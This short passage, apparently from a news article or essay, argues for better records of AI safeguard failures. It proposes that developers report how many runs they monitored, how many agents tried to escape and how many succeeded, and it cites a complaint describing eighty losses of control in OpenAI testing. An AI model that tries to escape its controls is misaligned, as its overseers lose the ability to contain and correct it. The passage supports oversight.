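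Better records would at least allow estimates of how often safeguards fail. Eighty losses of control would imply a much higher failure rate if OpenAI ran a thousand tests than if it ran ten million, and the accounts of the complaint don't include the total. Developers could report how many runs they monitored, how many agents tried to get out, and how many succeeded, so that a regulator could see whether safeguards were failing less often as the models improved.
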